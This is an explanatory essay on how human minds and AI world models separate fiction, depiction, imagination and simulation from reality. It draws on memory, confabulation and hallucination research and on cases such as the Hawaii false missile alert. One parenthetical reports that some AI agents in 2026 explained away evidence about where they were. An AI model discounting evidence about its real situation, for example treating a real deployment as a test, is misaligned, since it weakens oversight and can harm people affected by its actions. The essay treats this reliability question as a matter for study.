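# How learned world models separate fiction, depiction and reality, and why values depend on it

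## What it means for a mind or a model to treat an event as real

The reality status of an event is whether a person or an AI system treats it as something that actually happened or as fictional, depicted, imagined or simulated. The same event can be treated in any of these ways. Suppose a river floods a school overnight, leaving a metre of water on the ground floor, and a caretaker wades through it. A novelist puts the same flood in a chapter, a photographer takes a picture of it, a parent lies awake imagining it, and a training simulator shows it to a rescue crew.

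A real event and a fictional one can have the same content. The novelist and a local reporter could write the same sentence about a flood, and a good simulator could put the same pixels on a screen as a live camera. Treating the flood as real changes what follows from it. If the flood is in the street, the wiring is unsafe, the next town downstream has a few hours, and somebody should cut the power. The flood in the novel makes the heroine miss her lessons but implies nothing about the next town. The flood the parent imagines is mostly evidence about the parent, though it may be a good reason to buy sandbags. The crew in the simulator should do nearly everything they would do in a real flood, but they should not telephone the real school.

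A depiction (a picture, film or description of a thing, as opposed to the thing itself) need not be a fiction. A photograph may show a real flood. It is then good evidence that the flood happened, though perhaps not recently, and destroying the photograph would have no effect on the flood. A still from a disaster film is also a depiction, but of a flood that never happened.

### Information that may travel freely

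In *Consider the Source*, the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000) argue that a mind treats information as true when it lets any of its processes use that information and combine it with anything else it holds. They call this architectural truth, and it doesn't depend on any feeling that the information is real. The simplest minds have no label for "true". They treat everything they store as reality, and newer information overwrites older information. Because labels take resources to maintain, an efficient design labels only the information that shouldn't be treated as true.

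The marks work like brackets with headings such as "in the novel", "suppose that" or "she is pretending that". Information inside the brackets can combine with other information there, but it cannot get out. A child who watches her mother talk into a banana files "it is a telephone" under pretending, so she forms no false beliefs about bananas. In another of Cosmides and Tooby's examples, Othello supposes that his wife has been unfaithful with Cassio, and infers that Cassio, his friend, has betrayed him. Inside the supposition, this is the ordinary reasoning people need to make plans and test claims. If the conclusion gets out of the brackets, Othello has an unsupported belief about Cassio. Information can legitimately leave the brackets if evidence shows that the supposition is true, or if somebody makes it true, as when a hunter works out that a monkey would be trapped if a branch were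 gone, and then breaks the branch.

Their argument describes what a mind that uses a lot of local, second-hand information would need, but leaves open how any actual brain meets that need. The criterion is still useful for both machines and people, because it depends on what a representation can affect. It also explains why behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a mind treats an event as real. People can act as if there were a leopard in the shadows without believing there is one, and the crew in the simulator respond to events they don't believe are happening.

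### World models, activations and probes

A world model is what a system has learned about how things are and how they change, which it uses to predict and plan. *From Tokens to States* (2026) writes it as four items, $(S, A, T, \rho_0)$. For the river, $S$ is the set of possible states (water levels, sluice gates open or shut) and $A$ is the set of actions, such as opening a gate. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. To plan, the system applies $T$ repeatedly, simulating how a flood would develop before it moves a gate. Any planner therefore represents floods that have not happened in the same format as the real one, and only its record of which state is current distinguishes them.

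Researchers who study neural networks often mean something narrower. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The weights stay put once training is over. The activations are the numbers that the units produce while the network processes one particular input, so they change with every sentence or image. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look for the world model in those activations. In their setup a world $W$ produces data through some process of observation $\alpha$, and the first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the data into activations. The network contains a world model $M$ if some simple function $g$ recovers from the activations what a simplifying map $\varphi$ would have given if applied to the world directly:

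$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room, the observation is a camera image, and $M$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. The definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions for later work.

The function $g$ is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a network's activations. It has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the property itself and so reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues add that the network has learned the model only if no equally simple function could read the same property directly from the raw input. This condition matters for reality status because a probe that separates stories from news may only be detecting phrases like "once upon a time". Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain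 the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

The setup also makes clear which world a text-trained network is observing. In one of the worked examples, the data are product reviews, the world is the people who wrote them, and $M$ is the writer's mood. People produce the text, so a river they describe, if it exists, is one step further removed from the data.

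### What predicting text rewards

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to each possible next token. Then they adjust the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable, and repeat this across an enormous body of writing. Roland and So (2026) explain the idea in *Generative AI & Fictionality* with the phrase "Call me Ishmael". Older systems counted how often "Ishmael" followed "Call me", while a neural network learns rules that also apply to sequences that were not in its training text.

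Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, adjusting the same weights as the first round of training. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant or a specialist. The basic procedure doesn't label documents as true or invented in either round.

The material is mixed. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that unlikely events are over-reported on the internet, which also contains many pages about fantasy universes and a fair amount of nonsense.

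A predictor does better on this mixture if it tracks what sort of text it is reading. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* gives readers a passage to finish by somebody six weeks into using a moisturiser, which is easier for anyone who recognises it as a product review. In an invented example, a sentence about a rising river appears equally often in news reports and fairy tales, and only two words can follow it. One of them, "officials", follows nine times in ten in the news and one time in ten in the tales. A predictor that ignores genre can do no better than even odds, for an average surprise of one bit per sentence. One that identifies the genre from cues such as a dateline or a talking fish lowers the average to about 0.47 bits. Training pushes towards lower surprise, and so towards tracking genre wherever such cues exist. It favours tracking individual writers and characters for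 the same reason. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the trained predictor as able to simulate a huge cast of real and fictional people, including the assistant that users meet.

Training rewards a predictor only for predicting the next token. After a flood in a newspaper, the right output is more of the newspaper, and after a flood in a novel, it is more of the novel. The score doesn't depend on warning anyone in either case. One predictor could sort its text into what happened and what people made up, while another could sort the same text into two regions of one world, distinguished by details such as datelines and heroines. If both assign the same probabilities, they get the same training score.

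People write stories, factual accounts, and texts about what is fictional and what is real, so a model trained to predict text is rewarded for continuing "Sherlock Holmes was" correctly in both a story and an encyclopedia. This rewards the ability to state the difference between fiction and reality when the text calls for it. Prediction alone does not teach the model to act in accordance with that difference, which requires something else, such as fine-tuning that scores what the model does.

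*From Tokens to States* shows that every language model of the usual kind fits the formal definition of a world model. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A network with random weights that had learned no English would also fit the definition, so meeting it does not show that a model represents what the text describes. Researchers need probes to test whether the activations represent, for example, a river mentioned in the text.

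### Four questions that people run together

"Is it real?" can mean at least four things:

- Is the claim true?
- Is the text, picture or film fiction?
- Did I perceive this, or did I generate it?
- Is my present situation real, or has somebody staged it?

Falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient for fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes a historical novelist whose invented scenes match, by luck, what happened. The book is still a novel, even though every sentence in it is true. A physics textbook also doesn't become fiction because it contains a mistake.

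The wording of a passage does not determine whether it is fiction. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compares a sentence from the *New York Times* with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel. Both writers use words literally, but only the reporter is committed to the truth of what she writes, to having evidence for it, and to believing it. Murdoch is openly pretending to assert. Searle concludes that the author's stance, rather than any property of the text, identifies it as fiction. Kendall Walton and many philosophers since have looked to the audience instead. They count a work as fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, as tree stumps do when children pretend the stumps are bears. The dispute hardly matters for a system that learns from text, because on either view what makes a passage fiction lies outside the passage, and the system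 has to infer it from cues that any competent forger can copy.

A false belief differs from a fiction because it is about the actual world. On the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2025), in *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, proposes asking which world a thought refers to. He borrows an example from C. S. Lewis, in which children playing at burglars go quiet because they think they have heard a real footstep. While the burglars were part of the game, the children could not be wrong about them. Now they are thinking about the actual hall, and they are wrong if nobody is there. Nobody can measure the temperature of Harry Potter's room under the stairs, but the children can check the hall, because the physical world exists whether or not anybody represents it.

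Psychologists use the term source monitoring for working out where a memory came from, including whether the mind perceived something or generated it. The parent who lay awake may later have a vivid picture of water in the school corridor. Even if the school did flood, the parent may only have imagined seeing it. A version of this problem arises in language models because each token a model produces joins the text it reads next. The model's own guesses and the user's facts therefore sit in one sequence, and only context or special markers distinguish them.

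Whether an event is staged depends on the whole situation, and the content of a message cannot settle it, because a drill or a novel can include any sentence claiming that its events are real. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a report for the Federal Communications Commission, describes an unannounced missile drill on 13 January 2018. A supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started it by calling the incoming shift and pretending to be US Pacific Command. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but included the line "this is not a drill" in between. Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal sent a live missile warning to the whole state, and later stated that they had heard only the middle part and believed the threat was real. The officer refused to be interviewed, so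 the Commission could not rule out that they knew it was a drill and sent the warning by accident. In either case, "this is not a drill" was a false statement in the drill's own script.

### Two directions of error

If the officer's statement is accurate, the officer in Hawaii mistook a staged event for a real one, which is the same kind of error as mistaking fiction for reality. The opposite error is to mistake reality for fiction or for a test. On 11 September 2001, Boston's air traffic centre called the military's north-eastern air defence sector about a hijacked airliner heading for New York. According to the 9/11 Commission, the first reply was "Is this real-world or exercise?" The question was sensible, and Boston answered at once. Someone who had silently assumed it was an exercise would have lost some of the nine minutes left before the crash.

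Making a system more suspicious means it acts on fewer unreal events but ignores more real ones, and making it more credulous does the reverse. Let $p$ be the probability that the event is real, $L$ the loss from ignoring a real event and $C$ the loss from acting on an unreal one. Acting has the lower expected loss when $pL > (1-p)C$, or equivalently when $p > C/(C+L)$. If ignoring a real flood is a thousand times worse than a wasted call-out, even a 0.2% chance that the flood is real justifies the call-out.

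"Always act as if it were real" is a safe rule inside a sealed simulator, but it can fail when actions have effects outside the exercise, as they did in Hawaii's false missile alert. The drill began with a mock call, as planned, and was supposed to end with a test message sent only to a federal gateway. Instead, the message went to the public. The software listed live and test alerts in the same menu and used the same confirmation prompt for both. In a staged situation, a trainee or an AI agent with a network connection therefore has to establish both whether the incoming event is genuine and whether their own actions will stay inside the exercise, because they can be right about the first and badly wrong about the second.

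An agent meant to keep a town dry needs a world model that separates the river from reports, pictures and simulations of it. Otherwise its values have no definite thing to attach to (the problem of value targeting), and a picture of a dry town may satisfy them as well as a dry town would. The agent also needs to recognise the real river when it meets it. If it mistakes a real flood for an exercise, it may leave the gates shut however much it cares about the town.

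## Memory experiments in which imagined and fictional events are taken for real ones

Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind needs to mark any information it should not treat as true. Human memory doesn't seem to store such marks reliably. Since the 1970s, psychologists have had volunteers imagine actions they never performed and read stories containing false facts. Volunteers have later reported some of the imagined actions as things they did and some of the false facts as things they know. Still, people can usually tell whether they locked the door or only meant to, and any account of the errors also has to explain how.

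### Working out where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson came to the problem through research on how people understand stories. In one of her experiments with John Bransford, people heard about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace with thirty seconds to spare. They tended to claim later to have heard that he burned it, although the fire may not have been lit and he may have been hiding the document. Anyone who follows a story fills in what it leaves out, and these listeners couldn't separate their own additions from what they had heard. Johnson recalls in *Reality Monitoring* that she began to wonder what keeps people from fabricating everything.

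Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977), in *Fact and fantasy*, showed people some items more often than others, and also varied how often people had to produce each item themselves in a test. The more often people had produced an item, the more often they thought they had seen it.

In 1981 Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory of reality monitoring, the process of distinguishing memories of perceived events from memories of things thought or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the theory to all kinds of sources, including whether a piece of news came from a friend or a newspaper. Its central claim is that people infer where a memory came from using the memory's features, because the memory doesn't include a record of its source.

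Three kinds of feature matter most. Memories of perceived events tend to have more perceptual detail, such as colour and sound, and more information about place and time. Memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of mental effort, because the person had to assemble the image. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, stress that these are only tendencies. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a process that is usually right will sometimes mistake one for the other.

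A parent lies awake imagining a flood at the school. A year later, a picture of brown water in the corridor comes to mind, and the parent judges quickly, without deliberating, whether it was seen or imagined. The picture is in colour, the coat pegs are in the right place because the parent knows the corridor well, and the parent has no sense of having made it up. Those features are typical of something seen, so the parent concludes that they saw the flood.

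Johnson and her colleagues describe this in words, but the judgement can be written as a bet on the odds. Let $d$ be the amount of detail in the picture:

$$\frac{P(\text{seen}\mid d)}{P(\text{imagined}\mid d)}=\frac{P(d\mid\text{seen})}{P(d\mid\text{imagined})}\times\frac{P(\text{seen})}{P(\text{imagined})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of seen events and 20% of imagined ones leave a picture this detailed. If the parent starts from even odds, the odds are now four to one that the event was seen, and "I saw that" will be wrong one time in five. But suppose the parent went over the scene every night for a month, and 60% of imagined scenes rehearsed that much become this detailed. The odds fall to four to three, and the same answer is wrong three times in seven. The parent can't detect this change from the picture itself, and will be far too confident if they still trust vividness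 as much as before.

The deliberate judgement is slower and brings in other information. The parent asks where they were that night and remembers being at home. The caretaker was alone in the building, and the floor was dry by the time the school let parents in. Any of these facts is enough to show that the parent didn't see the water. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person rejects a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party after recalling that Frank was out of town. People tend to make this effort when a mistake would have serious consequences, and otherwise rely on the quick judgement. Time pressure and distraction make errors more common, and damage to the frontal parts of the brain can severely disrupt this checking. Even a careful check relies on further memories, whose sources the person also has to infer.

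Some evidence from timing suggests that people infer a memory's source separately from recognizing it. In *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, Johnson, Kounios and Reeder (1994) had people see some pictures and imagine others, then showed them words and made them answer at a signal. People could tell old items from new ones before they could tell seen items from imagined ones, so a person may at first know that something is familiar without knowing why. A stored source label that takes longer to read could also produce this delay. But accuracy about the source developed faster for imagined items than for seen ones, which is easier to explain if the two kinds of memory contain different features that people retrieve at different speeds.

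### Imagination inflation and the regression objection

After imagining an event, people can become more confident that it really happened, an effect called imagination inflation. Garry, Manning, Loftus and colleagues (1996), in *Imagination inflation*, gave 38 people a list of 40 childhood events and had them rate, from 1 to 8, how likely it was that each had happened to them. The experimenters had picked eight target events that most people would rate as unlikely, and two weeks later the participants imagined four of them. The experimenters then pretended to have lost the original forms and asked everyone to fill them in again. Among target events that people had first rated in the lower half of the scale, ratings rose for 34% of those they had imagined and 25% of those they had not. Ratings most often stayed the same, whether or not people had imagined the event.

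A nine-point difference is small, and it is a difference in confidence, not memory. People can be sure that an event happened without remembering it. For example, most people are sure they were born where their mothers say they were.

In 2001 two critics repeated the experiment with some changes, using younger and older adults, and argued that the whole effect was regression to the mean. Any rating contains some noise. An event that gets a 1 today may get a 3 next week but can't get a 0, so unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the events again, whatever they do in between, and unusually high ratings tend to fall. The critics found both changes in events that people had imagined, in target events that they hadn't, and in the rest of the list. They also reasoned that older people, who are worse at separating imagined from perceived events, should show more inflation than students,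 but found that they didn't.

Defenders of the effect agreed that regression was at work, but pointed out that each person had imagined only some of the target events. Regression should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events equally, so any extra rise for the imagined ones is the effect of imagining. In the critics' own data, events with low first ratings rose by an average of 1.20 points if people had imagined them and 0.76 points if they hadn't. On the question of age, the defenders noted that one of the events was finding a ten-dollar bill in a car park before the age of ten. For the older group, that meant finding the equivalent of about 120 dollars during the Depression, when there were few cars, and ratings of such an implausible event may be hard to raise.

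The defenders were right about the logic, but the comparison of 1.20 with 0.76 rests on only four events. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) is a better test. It is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. For each of 279 participants in Poland, the researchers randomly picked three of six target events for the person to imagine, so regression should affect the imagined and unimagined events equally on average. On a scale from 1 to 8, confidence rose by 0.74 points for imagined events and 0.18 for the others. The effect is therefore real and averages about half a point.

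Dudek and Polczyk expected more inflation in people who distrust their own memories, but didn't find it. Vivid imagery and a tendency to become absorbed in experiences also made no detectable difference. The experimenters gave some participants hints about why an event might feel familiar. One hint was to imagine the events through their own eyes, which is less typical of old childhood memories. The other was to rate how plausible the events were for a typical Pole before rating them for themselves. Among participants whose trust in their memory the experimenters hadn't manipulated, confidence in imagined events rose by 1.15 points without hints and by 0.40 with both. The source monitoring account would predict this, since people who can explain the familiarity another way needn't attribute it to the past. However, the hints had no effect on participants whom the experimenters had led to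 doubt their memories, and this comparison wasn't one of the study's main predictions.

Another line of experiments avoids the regression problem because the researchers know exactly what each person did. Goff and Roediger, in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), ran three sessions. In the first, people heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick", and either performed each action, imagined performing it or only listened. In the second, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined actions one, three or five times, including some that were new. In the third, they said which actions came from the first session and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one. The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first, even when the first session hadn't mentioned it.

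These actions were not chosen for their low ratings, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. The participants also reported having done the actions, which is a stronger claim than thinking they probably had. In a later experiment of the same type, false memories had less perceptual detail than true ones. The gap narrowed after five imaginings but did not close, which is roughly what happened to the parent's odds.

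*Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* reports an experiment in which people walked around a campus and either performed or imagined familiar and bizarre actions, including the proposal. Others watched the experimenter perform the actions or imagined the experimenter doing so. A day later they took a second walk, with some of the old actions and some new ones. Two weeks after that, some people remembered actions as having been performed when they had only imagined them once. This happened with bizarre actions as well as familiar ones.

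Imagining doesn't always damage memory. People who read that a karate champion hit a block often remember reading that he broke it. In *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021), people who imagined the scene as they read made fewer such mistakes. One explanation is that imagining a sentence while learning it makes the memory more distinctive, whereas imagining an event that never happened creates a new memory that resembles the memory of a real event. If so, the risk of false memories depends on what the imagined version could be confused with.

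### Learning facts from stories

In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) tested whether knowing that a story is fiction keeps its contents out of readers' beliefs. They used short stories whose characters discussed real-world topics and sometimes got them wrong. In one experiment, the stories affected readers' later judgements about the real world. In another, the story information stayed partly separate from readers' other knowledge. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form hybrid representations, which are only partly merged with general knowledge.

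Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning facts from fiction*, had people read stories containing correct and incorrect facts, then gave them a general knowledge test after a short delay. Correct facts in the stories raised scores, but readers also gave the incorrect ones as answers. They knew they had seen these answers in the stories, but they also tended to believe they had known them before the experiment, even when the answer was an error that people who hadn't read the story almost never gave.

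The parent has lost track of the source, but Marsh's readers could still name it and used the information anyway. In Cosmides and Tooby's terms, the information kept its source tag but was used outside its scope. Some of this leakage is useful, because novelists set invented people in real cities and get most of the geography right. A reader who refused to learn anything from fiction would have done worse on the correct facts. Readers need to learn the geography without believing the plot, and they seem to separate the two rather carelessly.

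In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the stories just as much. Easier stories, written for twelve-year-olds, didn't help either, though they should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes. Readers relied on the errors less, but still did so, when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. Many of the errors contradicted fairly well-known facts, so readers often had the knowledge to reject them but didn't use it.

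Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, gave students a story containing weak, unsupported assertions, set either at their own university or at another one. Only the version set at the other university changed their beliefs. The familiar setting apparently prompted students to check what they were reading. This is slightly worrying, as it suggests that fiction persuades best about places the reader doesn't know.

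Source monitoring alone would not reliably separate fiction from fact, because reading a novel and reading a biography leave similar memories of the setting and the page. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) therefore adds two mechanisms. One is reasoning about content, which is enough to reject dragons, and the other is a stored link between a memory and the concept of fiction. This link is close to the kind of label that Johnson's framework does not use, but Marsh's readers show that people can have the link and still not act on it.

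### Whether understanding starts with believing

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had a more radical explanation for this kind of credulity. Following Spinoza, he argued that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a later step that takes effort. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to Descartes, in which people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. If Spinoza was right, distracting people just after they read a statement should leave them believing false statements without affecting their belief in true ones. On Descartes's view, the distraction should leave them undecided about both.

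In 1990 Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone taught people supposed Hopi vocabulary through sentences such as "a monishna is a star". Just after each sentence, the screen showed whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone sounded at that point, and the participant had to press a button. People later correctly identified 55% of the false sentences without the tone and 35% with it. For true sentences, the figures were 55% and 58%. The interruption reduced accuracy only for false sentences, as the Spinozan view predicts.

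In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone, people read crime reports and recommended prison terms for imaginary defendants. They knew that statements printed in red were false. Some of them also had to search for a digit in a moving row of numbers as they read. These distracted readers recommended about eleven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. For undistracted readers the gap was about a year. Even a label as clear as red type failed when people had too little attention to spare for it.

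The main weakness of the Hopi experiment is that its false sentences carried little information. Somebody who learns that a monishna isn't a star still doesn't know what it is, and has almost nothing to remember. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov used statements that are informative when false. Learning that somebody does not own a television, for instance, reveals something about them. With these statements, interruption no longer made people treat the false ones as true. In 2009 Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people who know a subject well quickly reject false statements about it, even when distracted.

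These results rule out the claim that people believe, even briefly, everything they understand. They still allow a narrower claim, that readers accept a statement by default when they have nothing to check it against and denying it would leave them with nothing definite to store. This fits Cosmides and Tooby's account, in which the mind saves effort by labeling only the exceptions. The narrower claim doesn't fully explain why some readers accepted errors that contradicted their own knowledge. But Richter's participants were reading single sentences, while Marsh's were following a plot, which may leave people less inclined to argue.

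### What a system trained only on text has to go on

Most of the cues in Johnson's framework exist because seeing something differs from imagining it. A system that learns only from text encounters both real and invented floods as words.

For a model trained on text, perceptual detail is a doubtful guide to whether an event was real. A novelist may spend a page on the smell of a river, while the river authority's report gives its depth in metres. A learner that took vivid description as a sign of reality would often mistake the novel for fact and the report for fiction. The model also has less context for what it learns. A person may remember which room they were in when they heard some news, even though the news didn't mention the room. A training document has a time and place only if its text includes them, and a change to the model's weights doesn't record which document caused it.

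Training text carries no traces of a text-only learner's own mental effort, because other people wrote it. During training, the learner therefore has only outside sources to tell apart, which is the harder task for people. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, found that students could distinguish what they had produced themselves from what came from outside more easily than they could distinguish two outside sources. The model has to distinguish its own output from outside text only later, when it reads back what it has just written. High probability might then partly substitute for traces of effort, since a model usually assigns high probability to its own words, but it also does so for any ordinary sentence from a user.

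The parent's deliberate check was to ask where they had been that night, which a text-only system can't do because it wasn't anywhere. It can still check whether an account agrees with others, whether the events are possible, and whether anything in the text identifies its genre. These checks will identify stories about dragons as fiction, along with most novels that come with a title page. They are weakest on realistic fiction that has lost its label, such as a story about a small flood in a real town, copied to a web page without its cover.

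## Confabulation, hallucination and the brain's checks on what is real

The volunteers in the memory experiments made small mistakes about toothpicks and general knowledge, but brain damage can cause much larger mistakes, which people act on. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a brain aneurysm burst. She was sure she worked at the clinic, and kept walking out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain areas involved in memory, searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court.

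Clinicians call it confabulation when someone gives a false account without meaning to deceive or noticing that it is false. This happens most often in conversation, and the person may know perfectly well where they are. The psychiatrist and the lawyer had what Schnider calls behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Patients with it have lost much of their memory, are wrong about the date, the place or their own situation, and act on false ideas that mostly come from real habits. The psychiatrist really had worked as a psychiatrist, but she mistakenly thought that those memories applied to the present day.

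### A recognition test that patients fail on the second run

Schnider and his colleagues designed a test for this mistake. People watch a long series of pictures and say when one has already appeared. The first run is easy, because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. The experimenters then start again with the same pictures and ask people to report only repeats within the new run. Now every picture looks familiar. When a boat appears for the first time in the second run, the right answer is "no", even though the person remembers it.

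Healthy people can tell without much effort whether a picture has already appeared in the current run, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do about as well on the second run as on the first. Patients who confuse reality often say that a picture has already appeared in that run when it hasn't, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. The more of these errors patients made, the more disoriented they were. When a patient's performance on the test recovered, the confabulations also stopped.

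When such patients had a localised injury, it was always in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes, or in areas directly connected to it. Schnider proposes that this region filters memories by signalling when one is irrelevant to the present. In his account, the brain treats a memory as current unless the filter marks it otherwise, which resembles the design that Cosmides and Tooby thought efficient.

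The filter seems to work early. In scalp recordings from healthy people, the response to a picture's first appearance in the second run differed from all other responses after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signs of recognition came at 400 to 600. If the early difference reflects the filter, the brain sorts a memory as current or not before the person recognizes it. That would help explain why patients are so sure of themselves.

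The orbitofrontal cortex also handles reward. In monkeys it contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and monkeys with damage there have trouble giving up a choice that has stopped paying. Psychologists call this kind of giving up extinction. Schnider thinks the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as no longer current. The psychiatrist's patients never turned up, and she went on expecting them. (In 2026 some AI agents also explained away evidence about where they were, but a likeness in behaviour is no reason to assume a shared cause.)

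To test the link with extinction, Schnider's group had amnesic patients predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the pattern as well as the others, but had more trouble switching faces when the target stopped appearing where they expected it. In a drug experiment consistent with this link, healthy people made more false "yes" responses on a hard version of the picture test after taking L-DOPA than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. The brain turns L-DOPA into dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward.

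The filter does less than source monitoring, because it only separates what applies now from what doesn't. Schnider reports that tests of deliberate source memory have failed to distinguish confabulating patients from other amnesic patients, though some of that evidence is his own unpublished data. He also suggests that the brain labels each thought as reality or fantasy when it stores it, whereas Johnson's framework has no such label. Confabulating patients do sometimes misremember things they have only talked about as real events. But this doesn't show that a label exists, because some of Goff and Roediger's healthy volunteers also wrongly remembered performing an action after imagining it five times.

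Other researchers think patients confabulate to fill embarrassing gaps in memory, or because they recall pleasant things more readily. Schnider accepts that such motives may shape what patients say, but found no association between gap-filling and acting on false ideas. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, his group also reported that positive emotion did not affect this filtering.

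Most of the evidence for the filter comes from this one group, and the test may predict confusion poorly among patients selected for having the same disease. One patient was so wary of the second run that he refused to call anything a repeat. He made the usual errors only when the experimenters told him that correct recognitions would count too. Only a minority of people with the typical injury stay confused for long, and nearly all of them eventually recover. Either other areas can take over the filtering or the injured region was never the only one doing it.

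### Three explanations of hallucinated voices

A hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as a voice when nobody is speaking. (Engineers also use the word for a language model's false statements, which are a different phenomenon.) Symptoms of psychotic illnesses such as schizophrenia include hallucinations and delusions, which are fixed false beliefs. Many people with schizophrenia hear voices, and so do about 1% of healthy people. Researchers have three main explanations for how something the brain produces can seem to come from outside.

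| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty source attribution | The person misjudges where a thought or memory came from | People credit their own words to somebody else more often than the reverse |
| Failed self-prediction | The brain fails to predict, and so to damp down, the effects of its own actions and inner speech | Errors concern what the person is doing, saying or thinking at the time |
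| Overweighted expectations | Expectation counts for too much against the evidence of the senses | People hear what they have learned to expect, mainly when the sound is faint or absent |

Researchers often test source attribution with a memory task. Participants see some well-known word pairs in full, such as "Laurel and Hardy", and complete others from the first letter of the second word. Later they say whether they saw the second word or supplied it. Calling a supplied word "seen" is an externalising error, a judgement that something self-generated came from outside. According to *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2016), a 2013 meta-analysis by Brookwell, Bentall and Varese found that patients with hallucinations made more externalising errors than people without hallucinations, whether healthy or ill.

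The pooled effects were medium to large, but the individual studies were small and inconsistent. *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* reports a median sample of 30 people in the clinical studies. A sample that size gives a reasonably precise estimate only if the true correlation is about 0.7, and few correlations in psychology are that strong.

Healthy people also make externalising errors. In *Monitoring what is real*, participants mistook their own contributions for outside ones more often than the reverse, however the experimenters presented the material. This could happen because people have only a weak memory of the effort of producing a word, or because self-prediction failed when they produced it. The memory task doesn't separate these explanations, so even a solid result in patients would not favour source attribution over failed self-prediction.

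If hearing voices has the same cause in patients and in healthy people, healthy people who are prone to it should also make more externalising errors. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 677 people, then tested 25 who scored high for hallucination-proneness and 22 who scored low. The two groups did equally well. In a second experiment, 124 people tried to recall whether they had said words aloud or silently, and proneness again made no detectable difference. The first experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that everyone who hears voices has the same trouble telling where their memories came from.

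Jon Simons, Jane Garrison and their colleagues have also looked for an anatomical difference. The paracingulate sulcus is a fold in the medial prefrontal cortex, near an area active when healthy people distinguish what they saw from what they imagined. Its length varies a good deal between people. In *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain* (2015), Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues studied scans from 153 people, including patients with schizophrenia who had hallucinated and patients who hadn't. A fold one centimetre shorter was associated with a 19.9% higher likelihood of hallucinations. *Evidence in cortical folding patterns for prenatal predispositions to hallucinations in schizophrenia* explains that the brain's folds form around the time of birth, mostly before it. Years of hallucinations or medication are therefore unlikely to have caused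 the difference.

The same researchers then compared 50 patients who heard voices, 50 healthy people who heard voices and 50 who didn't. *Paracingulate Sulcus Morphology and Hallucinations in Clinical and Nonclinical Groups* (2018) reports that only the patients had shorter folds. A short fold may therefore make hallucinations more likely in people with a psychotic illness, but it doesn't explain hearing voices in general.

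The self-prediction explanation comes from research on movement. When people move or speak, the brain uses its own command to predict the resulting sensations and dampen them, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. If the prediction fails for inner speech, the words aren't dampened and seem to come from someone else. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes a 2016 experiment in which healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words. Those prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one. This result fits failed self-prediction, but people would give the same answers if they mistook their inner voice for an outside one.

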